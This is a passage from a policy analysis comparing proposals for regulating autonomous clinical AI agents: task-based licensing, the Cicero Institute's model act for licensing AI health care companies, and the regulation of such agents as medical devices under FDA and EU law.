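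Next, the model works in the clinic under supervision, as a resident would. Human clinicians review its cases, and it must perform adequately over a set number of patients. The example leaves open who would review the cases in a place that lacks clinicians. Presumably the reviewers would work remotely, and somebody would have to pay for their time.

The model gets a license only after that, with a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. A patient who now waits weeks for an appointment, or drives for hours, could have an online visit in which the agent takes a full history and works through the problem. Some routine cases would end there, and the agent would escalate anything serious or outside its scope to a human.

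This cautious initial license would relieve the shortage only in part. A patient with a cold may need only advice, but one with a urinary infection needs an antibiotic, which a clinician still has to prescribe. Most of the capacity Bergman hopes for would have to come from a later, wider license.

The license lasts one or two years, with monitoring throughout, and then needs renewal. During that time, Bergman would require the clinic to validate the system on its own patients, measure their outcomes, set up procedures for escalation and for reporting adverse events, and decide when to retire the system.

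Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by developers' fees, to certify these systems. The office would set competency benchmarks with help from specialty boards and from the bodies that accredit hospitals and residency programs. Its certification would bind the states, which would stop judging the systems' clinical competence but would keep their rules on scope of practice, supervision, enforcement, transparency and insurance coverage.

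That division of power may be hard to maintain. A state that distrusted a certified agent could use its scope rules to require a doctor's signature on everything the agent did, and the federal certification would then place little constraint on the state. If Congress overrode those rules as well, it would be taking control of scope of practice away from the states.

### What the AMA means by a license

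The AMA started from physician control and arrived at task authorization. Its June resolution put AI tools under the treating physician's direction, but also ordered a study of how to regulate and license autonomous and semiautonomous AI that performs clinical functions (Awesome Capital, *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI*, 2026). On October 13 the AMA published a governance framework for agents that take on such functions. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, quotes the framework's principle: "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance."

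*AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) presents four questions for applying the principle. They deal with which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. Bruce describes them as a guide to both liability and licensure. Vaidya adds that an agent's wrong decision may hurt a patient before any clinician can intervene.

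A footnote defines licensure as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", not a license to practice medicine. So the AMA did not contradict its October framework when it announced in November that AI cannot be licensed as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*). The June resolution is harder to reconcile with the framework. An agent that has earned authority to act alone isn't obviously working at the treating physician's direction, unless the physician's choice to use it for a patient counts as direction.

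### Where the three proposals differ

| | Bressman proposal | Bergman proposal | AMA framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants permission | A federal digital licensing board, then each hospital for its own wards | A new federal office | The principle and footnote name no body |
| On what proof | Board exams written for AI, then a pilot in an implementation center | Human exams at or above the median, then supervised work in the clinic | Evidence that the agent can perform the function |
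| For how long | Until suspended or revoked, with yearly retesting | One or two years, renewable | As long as performance holds up |
| Who can withdraw it | The licensing board, or a hospital for its own wards | It lapses unless renewed, and the clinic can retire the system | The principle and footnote name no body |

The AMA's version is a principle that a legislature could adopt under either of the other two schemes. Those two differ most in where the evidence comes from. Under the Bressman proposal, a system piloted at a large teaching hospital would already be licensed when it reached the rural clinic, and only the clinic's own committee would check whether it worked there. Under the Bergman proposal, the evidence comes from the clinic's own patients. If "setting" means the individual clinic, as the example suggests, every new clinic has to collect its own evidence, which is safer but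 much slower.

They also differ on what should be licensed. Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?*, reports that Bressman and colleagues would license the base model and specify its scope. Bergman, commenting on a White House order about reviewing powerful models before release, objected that such reviews examine the model while "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". Even a model that did well in its exams can be dangerous if it has the wrong drug list or no access to laboratory results. The Bressman proposal leaves such problems to the hospital's committee.

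All of these schemes need a precise way to state what an agent may do. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy and assigns one to each combination of task and action within a workflow. At the third level, the software prepares an order, and a clinician authorizes it for that patient before release. At the fourth, the software carries out a bounded action without case-by-case authorization. The same agent could have fourth-level permission to book a follow-up visit and third-level permission to order a drug.

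Liu and Liu propose recording each permission and its operating conditions in an "automation scope of practice". A safety case, a written argument with its evidence, would link that permission to results from the actual deployment and describe the remaining risks. Liu and Liu don't treat more autonomy as a goal and accept that some tasks may properly stay at the lower levels. Their worked examples show how to classify a system but don't establish that any system is safe.

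### Who has the expertise to run it

In the editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, published alongside the Bressman proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility. They note that language models can make errors much like human ones, through gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgment, and that advanced practitioners such as nurse practitioners already work under closer supervision for some tasks than for others. But they expect a central regulator would still have to look for a model's specific dangers before anyone used it. They also consider responsibility for errors an unsolved problem. Medical boards know how to license clinicians, but Rittenberg and colleagues doubt that similar bodies with enough expertise in AI will be easy to build.

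The proposals partly address the objections to them. Bressman and colleagues would keep the FDA's premarket role and specify who is liable at each degree of autonomy. Bergman's federal office would gather the experts in one place, whereas fifty state boards would have to compete for them. In a Medscape article that Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) reposted, Bressman conceded that the plan is ambitious and has many details to settle. Bressman considers its most important element to be stronger oversight after release, which is "not the strength of the FDA".

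Local expertise may be scarcer still. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, concludes that a few well-resourced institutions hold most of the capacity to oversee AI and that most hospitals lack adequate infrastructure for it. This is a serious weakness for both licensing proposals, which depend on checks at the site, and it would affect the rural clinic most. A larger health system could do the checks for the clinic, as long as it did them with the clinic's own patients.

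Until Congress acts, Bressman accepts state regulatory sandboxes, which relax some rules for supervised trials, as one way to move faster. Bressman told Penn LDI that states should agree on standards as they build these sandboxes, and should write the standards themselves rather than leave them to model developers.

### What an exam score predicts

Exams work reasonably well for doctors because a student who can answer hard questions about heart failure has usually also spent years on wards, learning to notice when a patient is short of breath and when to call someone senior. A language model can have the knowledge without those skills. Models have scored far above the USMLE pass mark on sample questions since 2023, so requiring AI systems to match the median human score would probably exclude few serious candidates.

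Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, made a related objection in the Medscape article. McCoy argued that these systems need their own tests, rather than adapted board exams, because they don't think like people. A model may excel at one test and fail badly at another, which McCoy calls its "fragile frontier". The objection counts more against Bergman and colleagues, who would use the human exams, than against Bressman and colleagues, who want new ones.

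Even a test on the right task can overstate how well a system will perform in practice. In *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, researchers tested general-purpose models on retinal images but could not evaluate them in the clinical workflow, where less expert staff may operate the equipment. They warn that this probably inflated the results. Bergman concludes from the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool that predicts dangerous infections, that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

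Proponents answer that the exam only decides who may start supervised work. How much the supervised stage adds depends on how many cases are reviewed. By a statistical rule of thumb, if reviewers find no serious error in *n* cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. After 300 clean cases, that upper limit is 1 percent, or 100 serious errors a year for an agent that handles 10,000 visits annually. After 3,000 clean cases, it is 0.1 percent, or 10 errors. Bergman's example doesn't specify the number of cases, though that number matters more than the exam score. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error.

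Doctors make serious errors too, and McCoy warns against holding AI to a standard of perfection. For the rural clinic, the fair comparison may be with a visit three weeks later or no visit at all. A regulator would still need to know the AI's error rate to make that comparison.

### When the model changes

Passing an exam and completing a pilot without problems are evidence about one version of a system. Changing the model, its instructions or its source of drug information creates a different version. The Medscape article raises the possibility that updates subtly shift a system's responses away from the task it was approved for. Yearly retesting could take up to twelve months to catch such a shift, and a system could go through several versions during a two-year license.

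A rule that any change voids the license would be simple, but it would push vendors to avoid changing their systems, even to fix known faults. It would also clash with the disciplinary powers in the Bressman proposal, because a patch ordered by a board would create a new, untested version and so void the license. But if no change voids the license, it may soon cover a version that nobody has tested.

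Proponents can fairly reply that software is much easier to retest than people. A developer can rerun thousands of test cases overnight after every update. Updating the benchmarks, as Bressman and colleagues propose, also helps when the old questions have leaked into a model's training data. The supervised pilot is harder to repeat because it takes clinicians' time, but it best predicts how a system will perform in practice.

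An AI system's behavior can also change while its score stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each get 980 of 1,000 test cases right, but the new one fixes fifteen of the old mistakes and makes fifteen new ones. Clinicians who had learned where the old version tended to fail would now be watching for the wrong errors, so a retest has to compare the two versions case by case.

Liu and Liu's controls suggest a workable compromise. They would withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that support it fail, and an update could count as such a failure. An agent that had been ordering a drug on its own would go back to drafting the order for a clinician to sign until the new version had passed the old tests and a short run of supervised cases. The clinic would lose some capacity for a few weeks, but patients would still get care. This works only if somebody notices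 the change, and the systematic review found that current monitoring fails to detect drift and falling performance.

Under this view, once the law allowed it, the agent could order the 40 milliequivalents of potassium without a signature if its version were authorized for that task on general wards. If the patient's creatinine had doubled since the previous day, the authorization would not cover the case, and the agent would have to page the doctor on call.

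## The case for licensing AI services as health care providers

Task authorization permits an AI system to perform particular functions. Other proposals would have states license companies as health care providers that treat patients through AI, so a company could run something like a clinic with no doctor present. This is much broader than what the AMA means by licensure, which covers only a system's function.

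The main proposal is a model bill from the Cicero Institute, the Texas policy group whose bill helped prompt Tyroch's resolution. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the institute, according to Nonalgorithmic. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) has posted a draft with nearly the same text. ALEC is an association of mostly conservative state legislators and private-sector members that writes model bills.

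### What the sponsors argue

The case for licensing starts with patients who can't get care. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) describes closing rural hospitals, scarce specialists and long waits as present harms. By this reasoning, a legislature that waits until nobody doubts the safety of AI is choosing to let them continue.

Supporters also argue that patients will use medical AI whatever the law says. A Cicero Institute memo to legislators, also titled *The AI Clinical Services Act*, describes the choice as between unregulated AI outside the health system and regulated AI inside it. Someone who follows bad advice from a consumer app may have nobody to sue. A licensed company would owe its patients a professional duty, carry malpractice insurance and post a bond.

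The cost argument is mostly about who can pay. Insurers have no established way to reimburse an AI service that isn't a provider, so developers sell to patients with cash or to existing clinics, and poorer patients miss out. The act would bar private insurers from refusing to cover a necessary service only because a licensed AI company provided it. State programs would normally pay based on results (value-based care) or a fixed sum per patient (capitation) instead of paying for each visit. The institute expects the new competition to lower prices.

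Finally, the sponsors don't think doctors and nurses should set the limits on a service that competes with them. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practicing dentists, once told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board has no automatic exemption from antitrust law. That case and the AMA's long campaign against independent nurse practitioners give the sponsors' worry some support. The institute cites nurse practitioners, physician assistants and telemedicine as innovations that advanced through supervised practice.

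### Which services would need a license

The institute published the first version, the *AI Medical Services Act*, early in 2026. Bills in Idaho and Iowa followed it closely. ALEC's draft and version 2.0, dated August 17, moved the power to grant licenses from an independent board to a state official. Version 2.1 followed on September 25. All the versions before 2.1 sort AI into the same four roles:

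- Informational AI supplies data without suggesting any clinical action.
- Advisory AI analyzes a patient's data and suggests diagnoses or treatments, either to a clinician or directly to the patient, who then decides what to do.
- Supervised autonomous AI carries out a diagnosis, treatment plan or other clinical action while a licensed human supervises and can intervene.
- Fully autonomous AI diagnoses, treats, triages or prescribes without needing human supervision of each case.

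In the supervised autonomous role, the supervisor must be able to step in but doesn't have to approve an action first, so both autonomous roles allow AI to act without case-by-case review.

Whether a role needs a license depends on the patient's condition. Preventive care aims to reduce risk and is generally low-risk. Chronic conditions need continuing management. Non-critical conditions are unlikely to cause serious harm if treatment is delayed. Critical and time-sensitive conditions can kill or disable a patient who isn't treated promptly. A condition is categorized by what is reasonably apparent at the time. If apparent heartburn later proves to be a heart attack, a company that reasonably relied on the information it had hasn't broken the licensing rule.

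The table gives the requirements in version 2.0, which are the same as those in the first version. L1, L2 and L3 are the "autonomy modifiers" that a license would carry.

| Condition | Informational | Advisory | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | No license | No license | No license, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | No license | No license | L2 | L3 |
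| Critical or time-sensitive | No license | L1, unless it only informs a person's own judgment | L2 | L3 |

The exemptions weaken one of the sponsors' arguments. Advisory AI may speak directly to patients and needs no license for preventive or chronic care. An app that suggests a new diabetes drug but leaves the decision to the patient could stay unlicensed. Many of the consumer apps that the memo warns about would therefore still need no license.

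At the other end of the table, a company could get a license for fully autonomous care of critical conditions. Hospitals may be reluctant to use such a service. Anderson, of the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that health systems are "deeply concerned about the use of agents in high-risk use cases".

Each license also has a base class. Class A is for clinical services that don't rely on FDA clearance. Class B is for software whose legal use depends on FDA clearance or approval, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis. A company whose uncleared agent adjusted blood pressure drugs, with a doctor able to intervene, would need a Class A license with modifier L2. A fourth modifier, L0, is for services that are exempt but get licensed anyway so that they can bill on their own or enter practice agreements.

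Companies with L2 or L3 could order tests, devices and prescription drugs other than controlled substances, but only people or entities authorized to dispense or administer the drugs could do so. Within its class and modifier, a company's scope would depend on the technical specifications and intended uses it had filed with the state, and on the standard of care for a prudent human in the same specialty. The company would therefore propose its own scope, whereas under task authorization the regulator writes the list of permitted tasks.

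### From application to full license

Under version 2.0 of the act, an applicant would need malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, with suggested limits of $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total. It would also need a bond of at least $50,000, background checks on major owners, and a plan for transferring patients' data within 72 hours if it closed. Companies seeking L2 or L3 would have to name a physician as medical director, though that physician would not be automatically liable for the AI's output.

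The state would have 30 days to tell the applicant what was missing and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the project needed a full research ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the applicant could automatically receive a provisional license by swearing under penalty of perjury that it met the insurance, safety and other requirements. That license would last 90 days or until the state decided, whichever came first. The first version and Iowa's bill have the same rule.

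The deadline protects applicants from an agency that never answers. But an understaffed agency is the most likely to miss the deadline and the least able to check the company's sworn statement. The 90-day limit reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because an AI agent could treat many patients in three months.

Every ordinary new license would be provisional, and its holder would work in a regulatory sandbox. The first version capped this stage at two years. Version 2.0 makes two years the minimum, unless the company shows early that it clearly meets the benchmarks. During this stage, the state could restrict the company to certain counties, cap its number of patients, limit the conditions it treats, or require physicians to review a set number of cases. To get a full license, the company would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. It would then file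 annual performance reports, and the state could suspend the license if safety got worse.

One of two ways around the sandbox's limits is a "right to try" clause, which would let a company treat consenting patients despite limits on place or patient numbers if a physician attested that they had a high need. Anyone who lives in a federally designated shortage area or has multiple chronic conditions would qualify as high-need, which could include a large share of a rural state's patients. The clause would not lift limits on clinical scope or remove required physician review.

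The other way to get a full license is to hold one in another state for similar services. The company would not normally need to go through a new provisional stage, unless the first state's rules were materially less protective. If several states adopted the act, companies would have good reason to start in whichever state granted full licenses fastest.

### Who could narrow the scope

Version 2.0 would make it hard for a state to restrict all licensed AI services, for instance by banning them from prescribing blood thinners. The director of the state's occupational licensing division would make the rules, with advice from a nine-member board. A rule that materially restricted scope or created a new barrier to entry would need six votes from the board. The director would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive way to address it. A rule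 that loosened the limits would need no such vote.

The governor would appoint to the board four licensed health care providers, one member of the public and four members with expertise in fields such as AI, engineering or patient safety. If the providers and the public member all voted for a restriction, their five votes would be one short of the number needed. In the first version, an eleven-member board granted licenses itself and needed eight votes to restrict scope, so the seven members outside the technology and administration seats would also have been one vote short. In both versions, the governor could remove any member without giving a reason.

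The sponsors justify the two-thirds vote as protection against professional turf wars. But the four providers on the nine-member board couldn't pass a restriction on their own even under simple majority rule, which requires five votes. The board's composition already addresses most of the danger, and the supermajority mainly makes it harder for the other members to act.

### What happened to the bills

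The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 945* (2026) was introduced on March 25, 2026, and referred to the House Business Committee. Tim Frost of Cicero Action, the institute's lobbying partner, presented it there on March 27. According to the committee's *Minutes* (2026), members asked about human oversight, hacking and technology experts on the board, then voted by voice to hold the bill in committee.

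Neither state passed its bill, but Iowa's got slightly further. The chair of the House Appropriations Committee proposed it, and House lawmakers advanced it on March 24, as Iowa Public Radio reported in *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group, opposed it, arguing that licensing boards already have rules that evolve with medicine. The last action listed in BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) is an Appropriations Committee meeting on April 1.

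The Iowa text also shows that a grid like the one above is easy to misdraft. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* would have required a license for supervised autonomous AI when a condition is "both chronic and noncritical" or both critical and time-sensitive. Read literally, this would have covered managing long-standing eczema but not treating an ordinary ear infection, which is neither chronic nor critical. Version 2.0 closes this gap by covering conditions that are chronic, non-critical or both.

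ALEC's draft still had no recorded result in June 2026. An ALEC task force debates and votes on each draft, and legislators on the ALEC board must give final approval before it becomes official model policy. ALEC takes failed drafts off its website.

Some legislators want to block such licensing. Delaware's House passed HB 191, which would prohibit nonhuman entities from being licensed as nurses, physicians or physician assistants, and the bill was before a Senate committee by late January, according to the American College of Surgeons (2026). Its wording might not stop a later legislature from creating a new kind of license, such as the one the Cicero act creates.

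### A federal bill on prescribing

H.R. 238, sponsored by Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, would amend federal drug law so that AI could qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe. For AI to qualify, the state involved must authorize the technology and the FDA must approve it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025. A similar bill that Schweikert introduced in 2023 never left committee, and H.R. 238 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

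The federal bill, H.R. 238, would not be enough to let AI prescribe, because a state would still have to authorize it. The Cicero act could provide that authorization, but only Class B services would clearly meet the bill's FDA condition. Class A services don't depend on FDA clearance and would gain little from the bill. Their power to prescribe would rest on state law alone, while federal law already requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner licensed to administer the drug. It is doubtful that a company could qualify as one, especially since the act leaves it to others to administer drugs.

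Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, objected that H.R. 238 doesn't specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician would have to review prescriptions. He called the bill premature but expected AI prescribing to come eventually. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a Boston hospital, thought the technology was nowhere near ready. Models have improved a great deal since they commented in February 2025, but Fihn's questions about the bill's text still apply. In reply, Schweikert mainly argued that the technology is needed, saying that medical knowledge is growing fast and that technology could save time and money.

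### Objections from nurses and physicians

*Healthcare workers warn*, from AFT, a union that represents many nurses, reports health workers' concerns about the act. Vicky Byrd, head of the Montana Nurses Association, fears that it would give hospitals another reason not to invest in safe staffing, especially in rural areas. Michael Massey, a family medicine resident in Maryland, expects fewer doctors to choose primary care if hospitals turn its routine visits over to AI. In its memo, the institute predicts the opposite effect, with AI handling routine diagnostics and screening so that doctors can concentrate on complex patients. Neither side offers evidence about how hospitals would respond, and both could be right in different places, since a hospital that can't recruit anyone might use AI to stay open and one under financial pressure might use it to avoid filling a post.

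Massey described realizing during a visit that a patient's dementia had progressed and that the patient had missed several appointments. Software could easily have found the missed appointments. Noticing the decline in person is harder to replace, but that is an argument against AI only when the patient would otherwise have seen a doctor.

Massey predicts that profit-seeking companies would build AI to extract as much money as possible from every visit. The act's preference for value-based payment partly addresses this, because a company that receives a fixed sum gains nothing from billing for extra visits. It could still profit by providing too little care, or by recording patients as sicker than they are where the payment depends on their diagnoses. Savings to states are also uncertain, because a state's Medicaid program would have to pay for these services entirely with state money until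 federal officials agree to share the cost. The act doesn't create a right to bill Medicare either, which weakens the argument that licensing would improve access for older patients.

AFT also worries that the act's "anti-protectionism" language could undermine staffing requirements. The first version disclaims any intent to protect a profession's economic interests, market share or boundaries. But its limits on regulation apply to requirements adopted under the act itself, so a separate law on nurse staffing would probably remain in force.

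The threat to licensing boards is more concrete, because the act would bar other boards from imposing discipline or conduct rules that had the effect of restricting reliance on a licensed AI service acting within the act. The act might therefore forbid a medical board to follow the FSMB's guidance and discipline a doctor for relying on a licensed service without applying any judgment. The sponsors can reply that boards would keep authority over a clinician's independent conduct, and that a license would be worthless if fifty professional boards set different rules for the same service. But the act doesn't make clear where reliance ends and independent conduct begins.

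Bihorac, who publishes Nonalgorithmic, objects that the two-thirds rule and the bar on other boards shift the burden of proof onto the regulator. Version 2.0 goes further by presuming AI services are authorized unless someone identifies a specific safety risk backed by data. The sponsors' best answer is that each company must still prove itself against human benchmarks before it gets a full license. That answers the objection better for individual licenses than for general rules. Data on a rare harm often arrive only after many patients have used a service, so a regulator that suspects a danger might have to wait until some of them are hurt.

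Bihorac's other main objection is that the act's license binds a company while software makes the decision, whereas a physician's license binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. The institute replies that an AI that acts like a doctor would be "licensed, insured, and regulated like a doctor", and the state could fine the company or suspend or revoke its license. Suspension could work better than it does with a doctor, because it would stop every copy of a dangerous agent at once. But the state might hesitate to suspend the license if the agent were the only source of primary care in several counties.

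Finding out why the agent made a mistake could also be hard. The first version would require companies to keep a complete record of each version of their algorithm for two years, so that the state could replay a decision. Version 2.0 exempts components that the company can't access, such as general-purpose language models. If such a model had chosen the drug, the most important part of the record might be missing.

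Bihorac also points out that the damages cap, the two-thirds rule and the insurance provisions serve the economic interests of AI companies. The Cicero Institute is fairly open about this. Its *Unleashing Clinical AI*, written for the industry, offers investors legal certainty and startups a way to avoid years of waiting for federal device clearance. Version 2.0 also dropped two patient protections from the first version. One banned prompts designed to make patients ask for a drug purely for the company's gain, and the other required a company that recommended its own affiliate to offer two alternatives. The ban on advertising during care remains. Utah's November draft, by contrast, offers "no shelter from a malpractice claim", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

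Free-market critics dislike the act for nearly the opposite reason. Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, gave Idaho's bill a score of minus six for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, citing its new board, fees, penalties and barriers to entry. A large company could absorb the insurance, bond and reporting costs more easily than a small one, so a law meant to stop doctors from keeping out rivals might protect the first AI companies to get licenses.

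Under this view, a company with an L2 or L3 license could let its agent order the 40 milliequivalents of potassium without a doctor's signature, if the hospital also allowed it, and a nurse would give the dose. If the patient's creatinine had doubled since the previous day, the act wouldn't automatically require a doctor to review the case. The agent's authority would depend on the company's filed specifications and on what a prudent clinician would do.

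## The case for regulating clinical AI as a medical device

The Cicero act would treat an AI company rather like a clinic, whereas device law would treat the company's software as a product, as it already treats pacemakers, infusion pumps and many diagnostic programs. The FDA would decide whether an AI system is safe and effective enough to sell and for what purpose, and the states would keep regulating the people who use it.

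The device industry strongly supports this arrangement. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to remain the only federal regulator of AI-enabled devices. Its members have spent years learning the FDA's procedures and have an obvious interest in keeping them, but those procedures have some advantages over licensing.

### What product law offers

A company needs the FDA's permission only once to sell a device in all fifty states. Federal law also stops states from adding device requirements that differ from the federal ones. Courts have applied this restriction much more strictly to the riskiest devices than to those the FDA allows on the market because they resemble an older product.

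Device regulation requires evidence before a product is sold. Makers of high-risk devices usually have to run clinical trials. For most moderate-risk devices, makers have to show only that a new product is as safe and effective as one already on the market, often without a trial. Even that is more than the Cicero act would require of a company that received a provisional license because the state missed a deadline.

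After a device is sold, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, and the FDA can order a recall if the device could seriously harm people. A recall could stop every copy of a faulty agent, as could suspending the company's license.

Product law also avoids the question of whether software can be a practitioner. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes a statement that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Federal rules require an assessment of character for a hospital's medical staff, but product law requires none for an agent and places the duties on the manufacturer.

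### Where the FDA's authority stops

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the FDA regulates medical products but not the practice of medicine. The FDA decides whether a company may sell an infusion pump, and state law determines who may set the dose. Federal law protects this boundary by allowing off-label use, in which doctors use a legally marketed device for purposes the FDA never reviewed.

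An AI agent that orders drugs is a product, but it does something that states regulate as clinical practice. FDA clearance would allow its maker to sell it for that purpose but wouldn't authorize it to write orders under state law. H.R. 238 would require both FDA approval and state authorization before AI could prescribe.

### Four criteria for decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify for this exemption, software must meet all four criteria below. The examples come from FDA's guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

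| The software must | Example that meets the criterion | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitor | Reading a potassium result in the patient's record | Working out the potassium level from the testing instrument's raw signal |
| Display, analyze or print medical information | Using a diagnosis, laboratory results and treatment guidelines | Using a file of the patient's genetic variants |
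| Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Ranking treatment options for a patient's arthritis | Calculating an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes |
| Let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Showing which guideline applies and how the patient matches it | Suggesting follow-up after a mammogram without showing what drove the suggestion |

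In deciding whether software is a medical device, the FDA counts as a health professional anyone whom a state or other governing body licenses, registers or certifies to give care. Software that advises a nurse can therefore fall outside the device definition, even though the AMA wouldn't accept the nurse as its "qualified human". Software that advises patients is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules for some lower-risk functions.

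Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chair of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that Congress hadn't written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency issued a revision on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the revision as incremental.

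Software that gives a single, specific directive still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. This change matters a good deal for agents that draft orders.

Urgency can also make advisory software a medical device. Low potassium makes the heart drug digoxin more dangerous. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can be exempt, but software that assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device, partly because the doctor may have no time to check its reasoning. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, which the agency considers worse under time pressure.

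### From suggesting a fluid to ordering it

Another exempt program in the guidance reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids. A doctor might see the list, notice that the patient's ankles are swollen, and decide against giving any fluid.

Suppose the vendor now lets the program choose a fluid and place the order. The data and model are the same, but the program is now a device. It fails the third criterion because it no longer makes a recommendation to a professional, and the fourth because nobody reviews its reasons before the order takes effect. LaRocco and colleagues also classify autonomous agents as devices.

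Adding an approval button wouldn't necessarily restore the exemption. If the software issued one directive and the hospital expected doctors to click through it, the FDA could still conclude that the software was directing their judgment.

### Intended use as a limit on scope

A device's intended use is the purpose for which its maker sells it. The FDA determines this from the labeling, the advertising and sometimes the design. Its permission covers only that use, and may specify the patients, the users and the setting. If the FDA cleared an agent to adjust blood pressure drugs for adults at home, the company couldn't market it for children or for patients in intensive care without going back to the agency. AgencyIQ's *What does the advent of generative AI mean for the FDA* points out that the same AI may or may not be a device depending on who uses it and for what.

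A device's intended use is much like a scope of practice, but it mainly binds the company that sells the device, whereas scope-of-practice rules bind the person who acts. A doctor may use a cleared device off-label. It is less clear that a hospital could do the same with an agent working alone, because the law gives that freedom to a practitioner treating a particular patient, and no practitioner would have made the choice.

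### The European version

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if the decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in Class I. An independent "notified body" must assess products in Class IIa and above before they are sold. The regulation has no direct counterpart to the American exemption for advice that a clinician can check, so a European hospital's advisory software is more likely to be a regulated device than an American hospital's.

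The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI devices that need a notified body's assessment. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The Act also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

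Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that matches a system's risk, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a clinician to approve every decision. An agent that orders drugs on its own could therefore comply if a trained person could monitor it and step in. The AMA's policy is considerably stricter.

These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. On either timetable, Article 14 doesn't yet bind device makers. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including supplying technical information to companies that build on their models. Those duties concern documentation more than clinical performance.

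### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

Most of the AI devices the FDA has authorized contain no generative AI, MedTech Dive reported in August 2026. That month the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA stresses on its web page for the paper that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out the ideas.

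The paper proposes rating risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm an error could do. In the FDA's examples, which Innolitics reproduces, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software that only gives advice can still rank high, and a directive output remains directive even if it tells patients to talk to their doctor.

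Riskier products would need more evidence. The maker would first test the finished product on tasks such as drug dosing, recognizing emergencies and expressing uncertainty. For agents, it would also test whether they detect errors in the tools they use and stop for a human before doing anything irreversible. The maker would then gather clinical evidence, ranging from tests on past patient records to a prospective study. One intermediate method is shadow deployment, in which the software processes real cases but clinicians never see its output.

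The FDA might compare generative AI devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The FDA cites Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's proposal for federal certification, so it is considering its own exam and supervised trial within device law.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't specified which generative functions are devices, how much testing each level of risk would require, or how its grid relates to the existing device classes. The FDA also hasn't proposed a separate framework for agents. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

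The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating both independence and harm, but wants software outside the legal definition of a device to stay outside it. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them.

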